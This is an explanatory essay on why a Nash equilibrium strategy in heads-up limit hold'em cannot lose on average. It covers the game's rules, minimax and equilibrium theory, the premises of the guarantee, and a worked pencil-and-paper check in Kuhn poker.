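# Nash equilibrium play in heads-up limit hold'em and its break-even guarantee

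## The game and what "unexploitable" means

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises in each betting round. It is the smallest variant of poker that people play competitively. The banker Andy Beal played it against a team of professionals for the highest stakes ever seen in a cash game, according to Johanson's *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016). *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported a strategy for the whole game so close to perfect that a human lifetime of play would not be enough to reveal the difference.

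Their strategy approximates a Nash equilibrium strategy, which poker players call unexploitable. A player who follows one exactly and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is easy to misread, and understanding it requires knowing the rules of the game and a few terms from game theory.

### The rules and the units

Every hand starts with two forced bets, called blinds. The dealer posts the small blind, and the other player posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and four rounds of betting follow, with five shared cards dealt face up between rounds.

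On each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet (or check if there is nothing to match), or put in one more bet of the fixed size. That last action is a raise if someone has already bet in that round. A round ends when both players have acted and their contributions are equal. If nobody folds, the players show their cards after the last round. Each player makes the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared ones, and the better hand takes the pot, or the players split it if their hands are equal.

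The table gives the amounts in big blinds (bb).

| Round | New shared cards | Who acts first | Size of each bet or raise | Most each player can put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | none | dealer | 1 bb | 4 bb |
| Flop | three | non-dealer | 1 bb | 4 bb |
| Turn | one | non-dealer | 2 bb | 8 bb |
| River | one | non-dealer | 2 bb | 8 bb |

The dealer acts last on three of the four betting rounds and so sees what the opponent does before choosing. Because this is an advantage, the players swap seats after every hand.

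The last column depends on the cap of one bet and three raises per round, with the big blind counting as the bet on the first round. Three raises is the maximum in most games, according to InformIT's *Playing Texas Hold 'em*. With this cap, a player can lose at most 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 24 bb in one hand, so stacks deeper than that don't affect play.

Published counts of the game confirm the cap on raises. With three raises allowed over the big blind, seven betting sequences end the first round without a fold, which matches the count in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011). On each later round, nine sequences do so, and a player can face ten different betting situations. The river therefore has 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670 betting situations, and a player can see about 56.2 billion combinations of private and shared cards there. The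 product is about 3.19 × 10¹⁴, which matches the number of decision points that Bowling and colleagues report for the full game, because the earlier rounds add too little to change the rounded figure.

Some rooms use a different cap. Ignition Casino's *What are the rules for Texas Hold'em?* lists a higher limit of five raises once only two players remain in the hand. If the big blind again counts as the first bet, a player can lose at most 36 bb. The 2015 strategy covers only the three-raise game, so it doesn't specify how to respond to a fourth raise.

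Edges in this game are small, so researchers measure them in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/g (the "g" stands for game, meaning one hand). In a $10/$20 limit game, the big blind is $10, so 1 mbb/g is one cent per hand. The $20 is the "big bet" used in the last two betting rounds. Limit players often quote win rates in big bets, so "BB" may mean big bets, each worth two big blinds.

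A player who folds every hand against an opponent who always raises loses the small blind as dealer, 500 mbb/g, and the big blind in the other seat, 1,000 mbb/g. The average loss is 750 mbb/g, or $7.50 a hand at $10/$20. By a rule of thumb that Johanson and colleagues cite, strong professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g, a fifteenth of that loss.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

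*Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) explains bluffing with a small poker game that also illustrates most of the vocabulary used here. One player, the bettor, holds a jack or a king with equal probability. The other, the caller, always holds a queen. Each has one chip in the pot. The bettor can check, which leads straight to a showdown, or bet one more chip, after which the caller calls or folds. The bettor always bets a king. Betting a jack is a bluff, because it wins only if the caller folds.

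A *strategy* gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. The bettor's strategy reduces to one number, the probability of betting a jack. A hold'em strategy must cover every combination of cards and betting, and it has two halves because the dealer and the non-dealer face different decisions.

An *information set* is all the states of the game that a player cannot tell apart because they differ only in hidden cards. The caller facing a bet is in the same information set whether the bettor has the jack or the king, so the caller must act with the same probabilities in both cases. Likewise, a hold'em player with two aces who faces a raise before the flop is in the same information set whether the raiser holds two kings or a seven and a deuce.

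*Expected value* is the average result of a decision or strategy over all cards and random choices, weighted by probability. If the bettor never bluffs, a caller who knows this folds to every bet, so the bettor wins one chip with the king and loses one with the jack, for an expected value of zero. If the bettor bluffs with every jack, the caller, likewise knowing this, calls every bet. The bettor then wins two chips with the king and loses two with the jack, and the expected value is again zero.

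The bettor does better by *mixing*, which means choosing between actions at random with set probabilities. If the bettor bets one jack in three, three out of four bets come from a king. Calling then loses two chips three times in four and wins two chips otherwise, for an average loss of one chip, the same as folding. The bettor averages a third of a chip per hand whether the caller calls or folds. The choice has to be random because the caller could exploit a pattern, such as a bluff with every third jack.

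Brown and Sandholm (2019) use rock-paper-scissors, an example of mixing without cards, to explain equilibrium play in poker. A *best response* is the strategy that wins the most against a given fixed strategy. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is paper. Against someone who picks each throw with probability one third, every reply ties on average, so none is better than another. Switching to all paper to punish rock is risky, because all paper always loses to scissors. In the miniature hand, the best response to a bettor who never bluffs is to fold every queen to a bet.

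Both games are *zero-sum*, meaning the players' wins and losses always add up to zero, as in a heads-up pot when the house takes no fee.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. In the miniature hand, the bettor bluffs with a third of the jacks and the caller calls two thirds of the bets. As shown above, the caller cannot gain by changing. The bettor cannot either, because a bluff wins one chip a third of the time and loses two chips otherwise, for an average loss of one chip, the same as checking the jack.

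In a two-player zero-sum game, the *game value* is a seat's expected result when both players play an equilibrium. The miniature hand is worth a third of a chip to the bettor and minus a third to the caller. Bowling and colleagues calculated that the dealer's seat in heads-up limit hold'em is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g, so the non-dealer's seat is worth minus the same amount. The game may have many equilibria that differ in how particular hands are played, but all have the same value. Even with an equilibrium strategy, a player who was the non-dealer on every hand against a perfect opponent would lose almost 9 bb per hundred hands on average. Alternating seats cancels out this disadvantage.

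*Exploitability* is how far below the game value a strategy falls against its best response, averaged over the two seats. With the dealer's seat worth about 89 mbb/g, a player who always folds falls about 589 short as dealer and about 911 short as non-dealer, for an average of 750. The dealer's advantage cancels out in the average, so this figure is easy to work out without solving the game. Other simple strategies need a computer. Johanson and colleagues found that a player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/g, more than one who always folds, and that one who always raises is exploitable for 3,698.

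An *unexploitable* strategy has zero exploitability, meaning that no opponent can hold it below the game value on average. If the players alternate seats, no opponent can make it lose on average. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is unexploitable.

### Three misreadings

An unexploitable strategy can still lose a session, because the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 bb. Over 1,000 hands, the total typically swings by around 160 bb in either direction. An equilibrium player finishes behind about half the time against an equally good opponent. Against one who gives up 50 mbb/g, the expected profit over 1,000 hands is only 50 bb, and the equilibrium player still loses more than one such session in three. Luck's effect on the average result shrinks slowly as matches get longer. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues,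 2017), an extended version of the 2015 article, puts the 95% confidence interval for a 100,000-hand match at 31 mbb/g, which is wider than the margin by which many strong programs lose to its solution.

The strategy also does not win as much as possible. Johanson calls an equilibrium strategy "defensive" because it is robust against any opponent but does not exploit what a player knows about a particular one. In the miniature hand, suppose the caller folds every queen. The equilibrium bettor, who bluffs with a third of the jacks, still averages a third of a chip per hand, while a bettor who bluffs with every jack wins one chip every hand. If the caller then starts calling every bet, the constant bluffer's average drops to zero and the equilibrium bettor's stays at a third of a chip.

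Johanson notes that the guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows every detail of the strategy in advance and has unlimited computing power to work out a reply. Only the player's cards and random choices need to stay private. In the miniature hand, the caller can know that the bettor bluffs with one jack in three, but not which card the bettor holds or how the random choice came out. The Alberta researchers put their solution online as a program called Cepheus, and visitors to the site could look through its strategy as well as play against it.

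### What players mean by "GTO"

Poker players usually call Nash equilibrium play "GTO", for game theory optimal, and Bowling and colleagues write of "game-theoretically optimal play" in the same sense. "Optimal" here refers to the best result a player can guarantee against the toughest possible opponent, not the most profitable way to play against a particular one. According to the Luckbox magazine article *Play Poker Like a Machine*, GTO play avoids the losses that follow when an opponent adjusts to an attempted exploit, but it earns less than a correct exploit would.

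Players also use "unexploitable" for the output of solvers, which are programs that compute approximate equilibria, and for their own attempts to reproduce that output from memory. The professional player Galfond argues in *Why I'm More Exploitable Than You* that people who come fairly close to a solver's play can still be very exploitable, because decisions on one round affect those before and after it. A perfect flop strategy helps little if the player makes mistakes on the turn and river. Galfond is writing about poker in general, but his point also holds for the limit game, since a best response can exploit the weakest part of a strategy however good the rest is. Even the 2015 solution is an approximation, and a best response wins 0.986 mbb/g against it, or just under a cent a hand at $10/$20.

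## Why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average

The guarantee goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlor games", 1928). John Nash introduced the equilibrium concept in 1950. Given both, the proof for poker takes a few lines, and it is easy to see which features of the game it needs.

### Von Neumann's minimax theorem

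Von Neumann wanted to know how a player should act when the result also depends on equally self-interested people. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes two simplifications that made the question manageable. Von Neumann treated a strategy as a complete plan for every situation, so each player chooses one plan without knowing the other's. He then replaced the random results of the deal with expected values. A two-player zero-sum game thus becomes a table with a row for each of one player's plans, a column for each of the other's, and the row player's expected winnings in the cells.

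In the miniature hand from the previous section, the bettor holds a jack or a king and the caller always holds a queen. This gives a very small table of the bettor's average winnings, in chips per hand.

| Bettor's plan | Caller folds to every bet | Caller calls every bet | Bettor's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bluff with every jack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluff with one jack in three, at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

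Without mixing, the bettor has only the top two rows and cannot guarantee more than 0. The caller, who picks a column, can hold the bettor to at most 1/2 by always calling. Where the result falls between 0 and 1/2 depends on which player guesses the other's plan.

When both players can mix their actions, the most the bettor can guarantee equals the least the caller can hold the bettor to. The strategy in the last row guarantees the bettor a third of a chip. A caller who calls two bets in three holds the bettor to the same amount, because a bettor who never bluffs gets 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and one who always bluffs gets 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

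Von Neumann proved that this happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write u(s, t) for one player's expected winnings with strategy s against an opponent's strategy t. If both players may mix, then

max over s of [min over t of u(s, t)] = min over t of [max over s of u(s, t)] = v.

The left side is the most the player can guarantee against the opponent's most damaging reply. The middle is the lowest limit the opponent can put on the player's result. The number v is the game's value to the player, and its value to the opponent is −v. Émile Borel had published on games of this kind in the early 1920s but could not prove the theorem.

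Heads-up limit hold'em has an enormous but finite number of plans, so the theorem applies, and each seat has at least one strategy that guarantees the seat's value. The 1928 proof shows that such a strategy exists but gives no practical method for finding one in a game of this size.

Von Neumann's player draws a complete plan from an urn before the game starts, whereas a poker player makes a random choice at each decision. This difference doesn't matter in hold'em. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, describe it as a game of perfect recall, in which players do not forget their own actions or anything they saw before acting. In such games, any way of randomly drawing complete plans has an equivalent set of probabilities for the individual decisions.

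### Nash's equilibrium

Von Neumann's theorem concerns the worst case for one player. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, considered lists of strategies, one for each player. One list "counters" another if each player's strategy in it earns the highest possible expectation against the other players' strategies in the second list. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself, so each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

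Nash proved that every finite game, with any number of players, has an equilibrium point. He also observed that in the two-player zero-sum case, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem. Nash (1951) specified in *Non-Cooperative Games* that the equilibrium points in this case are exactly the pairs of opposing "good strategies" from von Neumann's theory, which guarantee each player the game value.

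A definition in terms of best responses does not mention any guarantee, so it is worth seeing how one follows.

### The proof

Suppose the player is in one seat, say the dealer's, and uses s₁ while the opponent uses s₂, where (s₁, s₂) is an equilibrium. The player then averages v and the opponent averages −v. Now suppose the opponent switches to any other strategy t.

1. Since s₂ is a best response to s₁, the opponent gets no more from t than from s₂. The opponent's average is therefore at most −v.
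2. Since the game is zero-sum, the player's average is the opponent's with the sign reversed. The player therefore averages at least v.

In symbols, −u(s₁, t) ≤ −v, so u(s₁, t) ≥ v. The strategy t was arbitrary, so the bound holds against every opponent.

Steps 1 and 2 both depend on the assumption of two players. In step 1, there is only one opponent, so a limit on what that opponent can gain limits everything that can change at the table. In step 2, if there were a third player, the chips that one opponent gives up by changing strategy could go to the third player, and the equilibrium player could lose as well.

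Only step 2 uses the zero-sum assumption. An example in Nash's 1951 paper shows what can happen without it. Two players each pick one of two options. Each receives 1 if their choices match and loses 10 if they don't. Matching on the first option is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to −10. But that switch also lowers the other player's payoff by 11. Step 1 still holds, since the player who switches gains nothing, but the player who stays put is not protected from the other's switch.

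A house fee makes poker fail the zero-sum condition too, though less dramatically, since both players can then lose over the same hands.

The proof assumes nothing about the opponent's skill or motives, and the opponent doesn't have to know s₂ or play anything close to it. The proof uses s₂ only as a benchmark. Because s₂ is a best reply to s₁ and yields the opponent −v, every other reply yields −v or less.

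### Why the players must alternate seats

An equilibrium player averages at least the value of the seat, which need not be zero. If that value is v for the dealer, it is −v for the other seat, so over one hand in each seat the player's expected total is at least v − v = 0. This is the break-even guarantee. Brown and Sandholm state it with the same condition, that the players alternate sides unless neither side has a built-in advantage.

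Most games with betting in turn favor one side, and it is not always obvious which. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* compares two small games in which each player antes one chip and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. In Borel's game, the first player must bet or fold, and the second player then calls or folds a bet. With a bet the size of the pot, the first player loses a quarter of a chip per hand on average when both play perfectly. The only difference in von Neumann's game is that a first player who doesn't want to bet can check and go to a showdown. With that change, the first player wins a ninth of a chip per hand on average.

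Players had long believed that the dealer has the advantage in hold'em, and Bowling and colleagues proved it by calculating a range of values for that seat. The figures below use the midpoint of that range, 88.7 mbb/g.

If a player is the dealer for D hands and the non-dealer for N hands, the guaranteed expected total is (D − N) × v. The table shows the result for several splits.

| Share of hands as dealer | Lowest possible average | Expected total over 10,000 hands at that average |
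|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 mbb/g | 0 bb |
| 49% | −1.8 mbb/g | −18 bb |
| 45% | −8.9 mbb/g | −89 bb |
| 40% | −17.7 mbb/g | −177 bb |
| 0% | −88.7 mbb/g | −887 bb |

Being the dealer in 49% of hands and the non-dealer in 51% already costs a player more than the remaining error in the 2015 solution, which is 0.986 mbb/g. But if the players stop after an odd number of hands, the one with the extra non-dealer hand loses an average of only about 0.09 bb over the whole session, or 89 cents at $10/$20.

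Heads-up matches normally balance the two seats by having the players alternate as dealer, as *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* describes for a program that plays heads-up no-limit hold'em. Drawing the seats at random before each hand would also work on average, since random roles turn any asymmetric game into a symmetric one (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Securing Equal Share*). But random draws seldom come out exactly even. Over 1,000 hands, one player would typically be dealer for about 32 more hands than the other, a difference worth 2.8 bb. This is small compared with the effect of luck, which typically moves the total by 160 bb over the same number of hands.

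Changing the stakes can unbalance the seats even when each player is dealer for the same number of hands. If a player is always the dealer at $10/$20 and the non-dealer at $20/$40, the dealer's seat is worth about 89 cents and the other seat costs about $1.77, so the player loses about 89 cents on average over each pair of hands. The seats stay balanced if the stakes change only after both players have had the same number of turns as dealer.

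### Opponents who know the strategy, learn and adapt

Von Neumann found the worst case by supposing, contrary to the rules of the game, that the second player knew the first player's choice. In the proof, t can be any strategy, including one an opponent built after studying every probability in s₁.

The proof takes one more step if the opponent changes strategy between hands. Let h be everything that has happened before the current hand, including the cards shown down, the bets and the opponent's notes. The opponent can use h in any way to choose a strategy t(h) for this hand. The equilibrium player ignores h and plays the equilibrium strategy for the seat, and the cards come from a fresh shuffle. Given h, the hand is the equilibrium strategy against the fixed strategy t(h), so the equilibrium player's average is at least the value of the seat. This is true for every h, so it is also true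 on average over all histories. Adding up the hands gives an expected total of at least (D − N) × v, as before.

An opponent who starts out losing, say, 50 mbb/g can study the equilibrium player's habits and reduce the loss, perhaps to zero, but can't make a profit on average. The equilibrium player doesn't need to remember past hands or work out what the opponent is doing. This protection lasts only as long as the player sticks to the strategy.

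An opponent cannot get around the bound by quitting while ahead, provided the session has a maximum length. Whatever the score when a hand starts, its expected result for the equilibrium player is at least the value of their seat, so a rule for stopping only changes how the results are distributed. An opponent who leaves as soon as they are 20 bb ahead will have many small wins and fewer but larger losses. Timing can gain the opponent only an extra hand in the better seat, worth about 0.09 bb per session.

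### Why equilibria can be mixed and matched

Because heads-up hold'em is a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter that it may have many equilibria or that a player cannot know which one, if any, the opponent is playing.

Let (s₁, s₂) be an equilibrium with value v, and (r₁, r₂) another with value w. Suppose the player uses s₁ and the opponent uses r₂.

- Because s₁ guarantees v, the player averages at least v.
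- Because r₂ guarantees the opponent −w, the player averages at most w.

So v ≤ w, and the same argument with r₁ against s₂ gives w ≤ v. The two values are therefore equal, and a player using s₁ against r₂ averages exactly v. The pair (s₁, r₂) is also an equilibrium, because s₁ prevents any opponent from averaging more than −v and r₂ prevents any player from averaging more than v.

Nash noted in 1950 that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give each player the same expected payoff. In 1951 he used the term "interchangeability" for the property that players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. His matching game, which is not zero-sum, lacks this property. Both players choosing the first option is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second, but if the players follow different equilibria, each loses 10.

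In Borel's small game, equilibrium strategies can differ in which hands the first player bluffs with. With a pot-sized bet, the first player should bet every hand above 1/2 and bluff with any half of the hands below it. The bluffs can be the best of the weak hands, the worst of them, or chosen by tossing a coin each time, and all three strategies have the same guarantee of −1/4. They earn different amounts only if the second player makes a mistake, such as calling with too weak a hand.

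Because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, a hold'em player can learn one without agreeing on anything with the opponent. The player can take the dealer strategy from one equilibrium and the non-dealer strategy from another, or choose between two equilibrium strategies by tossing a coin before each hand, because the average of two results that are both at least v is also at least v. If two solvers play the same hand differently, that alone doesn't show that either is wrong. Bowling and colleagues note that their own strategy, which almost never makes the last allowed raise before the flop as dealer, is one example of equilibrium play and that other equilibria may play differently.

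A player can swap one equilibrium strategy for another only by replacing the whole strategy for a seat. Combining the flop play from one equilibrium with the river play from another can fail, because the right river play depends on which hands the player reaches the river with. If one strategy bluffs the turn with missed flushes and the other with missed straights, a player who combines them may reach the river with hands the river strategy was not designed for, and bluff far too much or too little.

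### What an approximate equilibrium guarantees

No one has an exact equilibrium for hold'em, so the guarantee a player can actually use is slightly weaker. Two numbers are enough to state it. Let L be the dealer strategy's average result against its best response, and let U be the most that any dealer can win on average against the non-dealer strategy. A player who alternates seats averages at least L in one and at least −U in the other. Per hand, the worst average is therefore

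(L − U) / 2 = −(U − L) / 2.

The quantity (U − L) / 2 is the exploitability of the strategy, which the previous section defined as the shortfall from the game value, averaged over the seats. The two are equal because the shortfalls are v − L and U − v, and v cancels when they are added. Researchers can therefore calculate exploitability exactly without knowing the game value.

L and U also bound the value v. No dealer strategy can guarantee more than v, so L ≤ v, and no non-dealer strategy can hold the dealer below v, so v ≤ U. This is how Bowling and colleagues arrived at their range for the dealer's seat, 87.7 to 89.7 mbb/g. Half the width of that range is 1.0, which agrees with the more precise figure of 0.986 mbb/g.

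At 0.986 mbb/g, the largest possible average loss is 986 bb per million hands, or $9,860 at $10/$20. Only an opponent who played the exact best response on every hand could win that much on average. With a standard deviation of 5 bb per hand, the total over a million hands typically swings by 5,000 bb in either direction, so the player using the 2015 strategy would still finish ahead of this opponent about 42% of the time. The argument about adaptive opponents still holds, with the slightly lower bound for each hand.

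Published exploitability figures do not all use the same convention. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) explains that OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, reports NashConv, which adds the two players' exploitabilities instead of averaging them. On that scale the 2015 solution would score 1.972 mbb/g. Figures for two strategies are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

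### The premises

A player can rely on the break-even guarantee when all of these conditions hold:

- Only two players are in the game, from the deal onward. A hand that starts with three players and continues with two after a fold is not the heads-up game, because the blinds and the likely holdings are different.
- The payoffs sum to zero, with no fee going to the house.
- The players spend the same number of hands in each seat, at the same stakes.
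- The player follows the strategy exactly, including its probabilities. In the miniature hand, a bettor who means to bluff with a third of the jacks but does so with half of them lowers the guarantee from 1/3 of a chip to 1/4.
- The opponent learns nothing about the player's cards or random choices beyond what the rules reveal. If the caller in the miniature hand can see the bettor's card, the caller folds to every king and calls every bluff, and the equilibrium bettor goes from winning 1/3 of a chip per hand to losing 1/6.

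## Checking the guarantee by hand in three-card poker

The proof in the previous section covers every finite two-player zero-sum game, so a small game can test it as well as a large one. The usual choice is Kuhn poker, from Kuhn's 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The game has bluffs, slow-played strong hands and difficult calls, but each player has only six information sets, so anyone can check the whole guarantee with pencil and paper.

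The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. The only possible bet is one chip, and nobody can raise. The betting can go five ways.

| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 |
| checks | bets | folds | second player wins 1 |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
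| bets | folds | | first player wins 1 |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 |

With six possible deals, that makes thirty different hands.

### Ruling out the plainly bad actions

Kuhn counted 27 complete plans for the first player and 64 for the second. Most of them include an action that no sensible player would take.

- Calling a bet with the jack is bad because the jack never wins a showdown. The player loses two chips instead of one.
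- Folding the king to a bet is bad because the king never loses a showdown.
- The second player should always bet the king after a check. Checking wins exactly one chip, and betting wins one or two.
- Neither player should bet the queen. An opponent with the jack folds, and the queen was already beating the jack. An opponent with the king calls and wins an extra chip. The first player does at least as well by checking the queen and then calling, which loses the same two chips to the king and sometimes catches a jack bluffing.

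Game theorists call such an action *dominated* because some alternative does at least as well whatever the opponent does, and sometimes better. Removing the dominated actions leaves five decisions. The first player chooses how often to bet the jack, how often to bet the king, and how often to call with the queen after checking and facing a bet. The second player chooses how often to bluff with the jack after a check and how often to call a bet with the queen.

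### Solving for the equilibrium

If an equilibrium player sometimes takes one action and sometimes another with the same card, the two actions must earn the same on average, because otherwise the player would gain by dropping the worse one. Ferguson and Ferguson call this the principle of indifference. Oddly, this means that each player's frequencies are determined by the opponent's average results, not the player's own.

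Start with the second player's calls. Suppose the second player calls a bet with the queen with probability y. A first player who checks the jack always loses one chip. One who bets it loses two chips to the king, and against the queen averages (1 − y) − 2y = 1 − 3y. The two opposing cards are equally likely, so betting and checking earn the same when

(−2 + 1 − 3y) / 2 = −1, which gives y = 1/3.

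Now let x be the probability that the second player bluffs with the jack after a check. A first player who has checked the queen and faces a bet loses one chip by folding. The bet comes from every king and from a fraction x of the jacks, so calling earns the same as folding when

(2x − 2) / (x + 1) = −1, which gives x = 1/3.

The first player's frequencies follow in the same way. Let a be the probability of betting the jack and k the probability of betting the king. A second player with the queen who faces a bet is indifferent when

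(2a − 2k) / (a + k) = −1, which gives k = 3a.

Finally, let c be the probability that the first player, having checked the queen, calls a bet. A second player who has the jack after a check loses one chip by checking. The first player has either the queen, which always checks, or the king, which checks with probability 1 − 3a. A bluff averages 1 − 3c against the queen and −2 against the king, so the second player is indifferent when

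[(1 − 3c) − 2(1 − 3a)] / [1 + (1 − 3a)] = −1, which gives c = a + 1/3.

No equation fixes a. The first player wins an average of 7/6 of a chip with the king whether they bet or check, so they can bet it as often as they like, provided they adjust how often they bluff and call with the queen to match. Because 3a is a probability, a can be anything from 0 to 1/3. The full solution is below.

| Card | First player to start | First player after checking and facing a bet | Second player after a check | Second player facing a bet |
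|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | bet with probability a | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Q | check | call with probability a + 1/3 | check | call with probability 1/3 |
| K | bet with probability 3a | call | bet | call |

Kuhn first found these strategies as mixtures of complete plans, with twelve basic mixtures for the first player and two for the second. Rewriting them as probabilities at each decision puts the first player's twelve on the single line described by a and turns the second player's two into one strategy.

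The first player bets one jack for every three kings, and so does the second player after a check. Whichever player bluffs with the jack, the opponent calls two times in three, counting calls with kings as well as queens. The miniature hand from the first section has the same ratios because it also has a pot of two chips and a bet of one.

Hawrilenko, a former limit hold'em professional, gave the general version in a lecture at MIT. If the pot is p times the size of the bet, the bettor should bluff once for every p + 1 bets with a winning hand, and the caller should call p times out of p + 1. In limit hold'em, the pot is usually several times the bet. If it holds 8 bb before a 2 bb bet on the river, p is 4, so the bettor should bluff once for every five bets with a winning hand, and the caller should call four times in five. The formulas assume that the bettor knows who has the better hand,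 so they are only a guide at a real table.

### The first player's guarantee

The indifference equations depend on guesses about which hands to mix, so the result needs separate verification. The easiest case is a = 0, where the first player checks every card. Facing a bet, the first player then folds the jack, calls with the queen one time in three, and always calls with the king.

After a check, the second player holds one of three cards and can either check or bet, so six averages cover every option.

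- With the jack, checking loses 1. A bet against the queen wins 1 two times in three and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of 0. A bet against the king loses 2. Betting therefore averages −1.
- With the queen, checking wins 1 from the jack and loses 1 to the king, for an average of 0. Betting wins 1 from the jack and loses 2 to the king, for an average of −1/2.
- With the king, checking always wins 1. Betting wins 1 from the jack and an average of 4/3 from the queen, for an average of 7/6.

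| Second player's card | Check | Bet | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Q | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 7/6 | 7/6 |

Each card comes up a third of the time, so the second player can win at most (−1 + 0 + 7/6) / 3 = 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Mixing actions does not help, because it yields a weighted average of the entries in a row, which cannot exceed the larger one. The first player therefore loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, however the second player plays.

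### The second player's guarantee

We hold the second player's strategy fixed and consider every strategy the first player could use. The first player has three options with each card: bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call a bet.

| First player's card | Check, then fold to a bet | Check, then call a bet | Bet | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | −1 | −3/2 | −1 | −1 |
| Q | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
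| K | 2/3 | 7/6 | 7/6 | 7/6 |

Suppose the first player holds the queen, checks, and calls any bet. A second player with the jack checks two times in three and bluffs otherwise, so the first player wins 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 on average. A second player with the king bets, and the first player loses 2. The two hands are equally likely, so the first player's average result is (4/3 − 2)/2 = −1/3.

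The best results add up to −1/6, so the first player can average no more than −1/18, and the second player never averages less than +1/18. The two guarantees sum to zero, so a player who uses both strategies and alternates seats cannot lose on average. This check did not use the minimax theorem.

The tables also prove that the two strategies are an equilibrium, because each one holds the opponent to exactly what the opponent already earns.

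Miao (2014), in *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker*, did the same card-by-card arithmetic for a version that allows a raise. The game's value stays at 1/18, and check-raising with the best card earns no more than calling. Raises matter much more in hold'em, where a player rarely knows that their hand is best.

### Which mistakes cost something

The first player's table for a = 0 also shows what each departure from equilibrium play costs the second player. Always betting the queen after a check earns −1/2 instead of 0 when the second player holds that card, which costs 1/6 of a chip per hand over all deals. Always checking the king costs 1/6 of a chip when the second player holds it, or 1/18 per hand over all deals. Bluffing with the jack costs nothing at any frequency, because both entries in its row are −1.

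The amount an error loses depends on which equilibrium strategy the first player uses. The next table gives the loss per hand for a second player who makes the error at every opportunity.

| Second player's departure | a = 0 | a = 1/3 | Any a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs with J too often or too seldom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls with Q too often or too seldom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bets Q after a check | 1/6 | 0 | (1 − 3a)/6 |
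| Checks K after a check | 1/18 | 1/9 | (1 + 3a)/18 |
| Calls a bet with J | 0 | 1/6 | a/2 |
| Folds K to a bet | 0 | 1/6 | a/2 |

As in Borel's game, equilibrium strategies with the same guarantee profit from different errors. With a = 0 the first player never bets, so a second player who would fold the king to a bet loses nothing by it. With a = 1/3 the first player bets every king, so a second player who holds the queen and sees a check knows the first player has the jack, and loses nothing by betting. Ferguson and Ferguson define a mistake as a strategy that at least one of the opponent's equilibrium strategies beats by more than the game value. By that definition, the last four rows are mistakes and the first two are not.

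Those four mistakes are the second player's only dominated actions. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, point out that if one player uses an equilibrium strategy and neither takes a dominated action, the first player loses exactly 1/18 per hand. The second player's equilibrium strategy similarly gains an extra 1/6 per hand from a first player who always checks and calls with the jack, 1/6 from one who always checks and folds the king, and 1/18 from one who always bets the queen. Its expected result does not depend on how often the first player bluffs with the jack, calls with the queen or bets the king.

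*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on a poker program that learns to exploit weak opponents, lists exact results for equilibrium play in Kuhn poker against fourteen simple opponents. The equilibrium player never averaged below −1/18 of a chip per hand in the first seat or below +1/18 in the second. Averaged over both seats, it won between 0 and about 0.166 of a chip per hand. Three opponents broke even, including one that bluffs with every jack and calls every bet with the queen.

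The cost table reproduces these figures. An opponent who never bets and folds to every bet makes two of the mistakes, checking the king and folding it. At a = 0.1 they cost 13/180 and 1/20, and adding these to −1/18 gives the first player 1/15, or 0.0667, which is the figure in the paper. (The paper gives its setting as a = 1/3, but that would make the result 0.222.)

### What the bluff does

In these calculations, bluffing helps the second player without any attempt to read or frighten the opponent. The second player's jack loses one chip on average whether it bluffs or not. The gain comes when the second player holds a king. Because some bets come from jacks, the first player cannot safely fold every queen, and the king wins more when a queen calls. Without the bluff, the first player can fold every queen to a bet, so the second player can guarantee no more than −1/18 of a chip per hand,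 even with the best choices elsewhere. Bluffing with one jack in three therefore raises the second player's guarantee by 1/9 of a chip per hand.

The jack is the right card to bluff with because it can't win a showdown. A called bluff loses with any weak card, but a queen that checks still beats a jack at showdown. Ferguson and Ferguson give the same reason for bluffing with the worst hands in von Neumann's game.

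Bluffing isn't necessary in every seat. At a = 0, the first player never bluffs and still has the full guarantee, but must also never bet the king.

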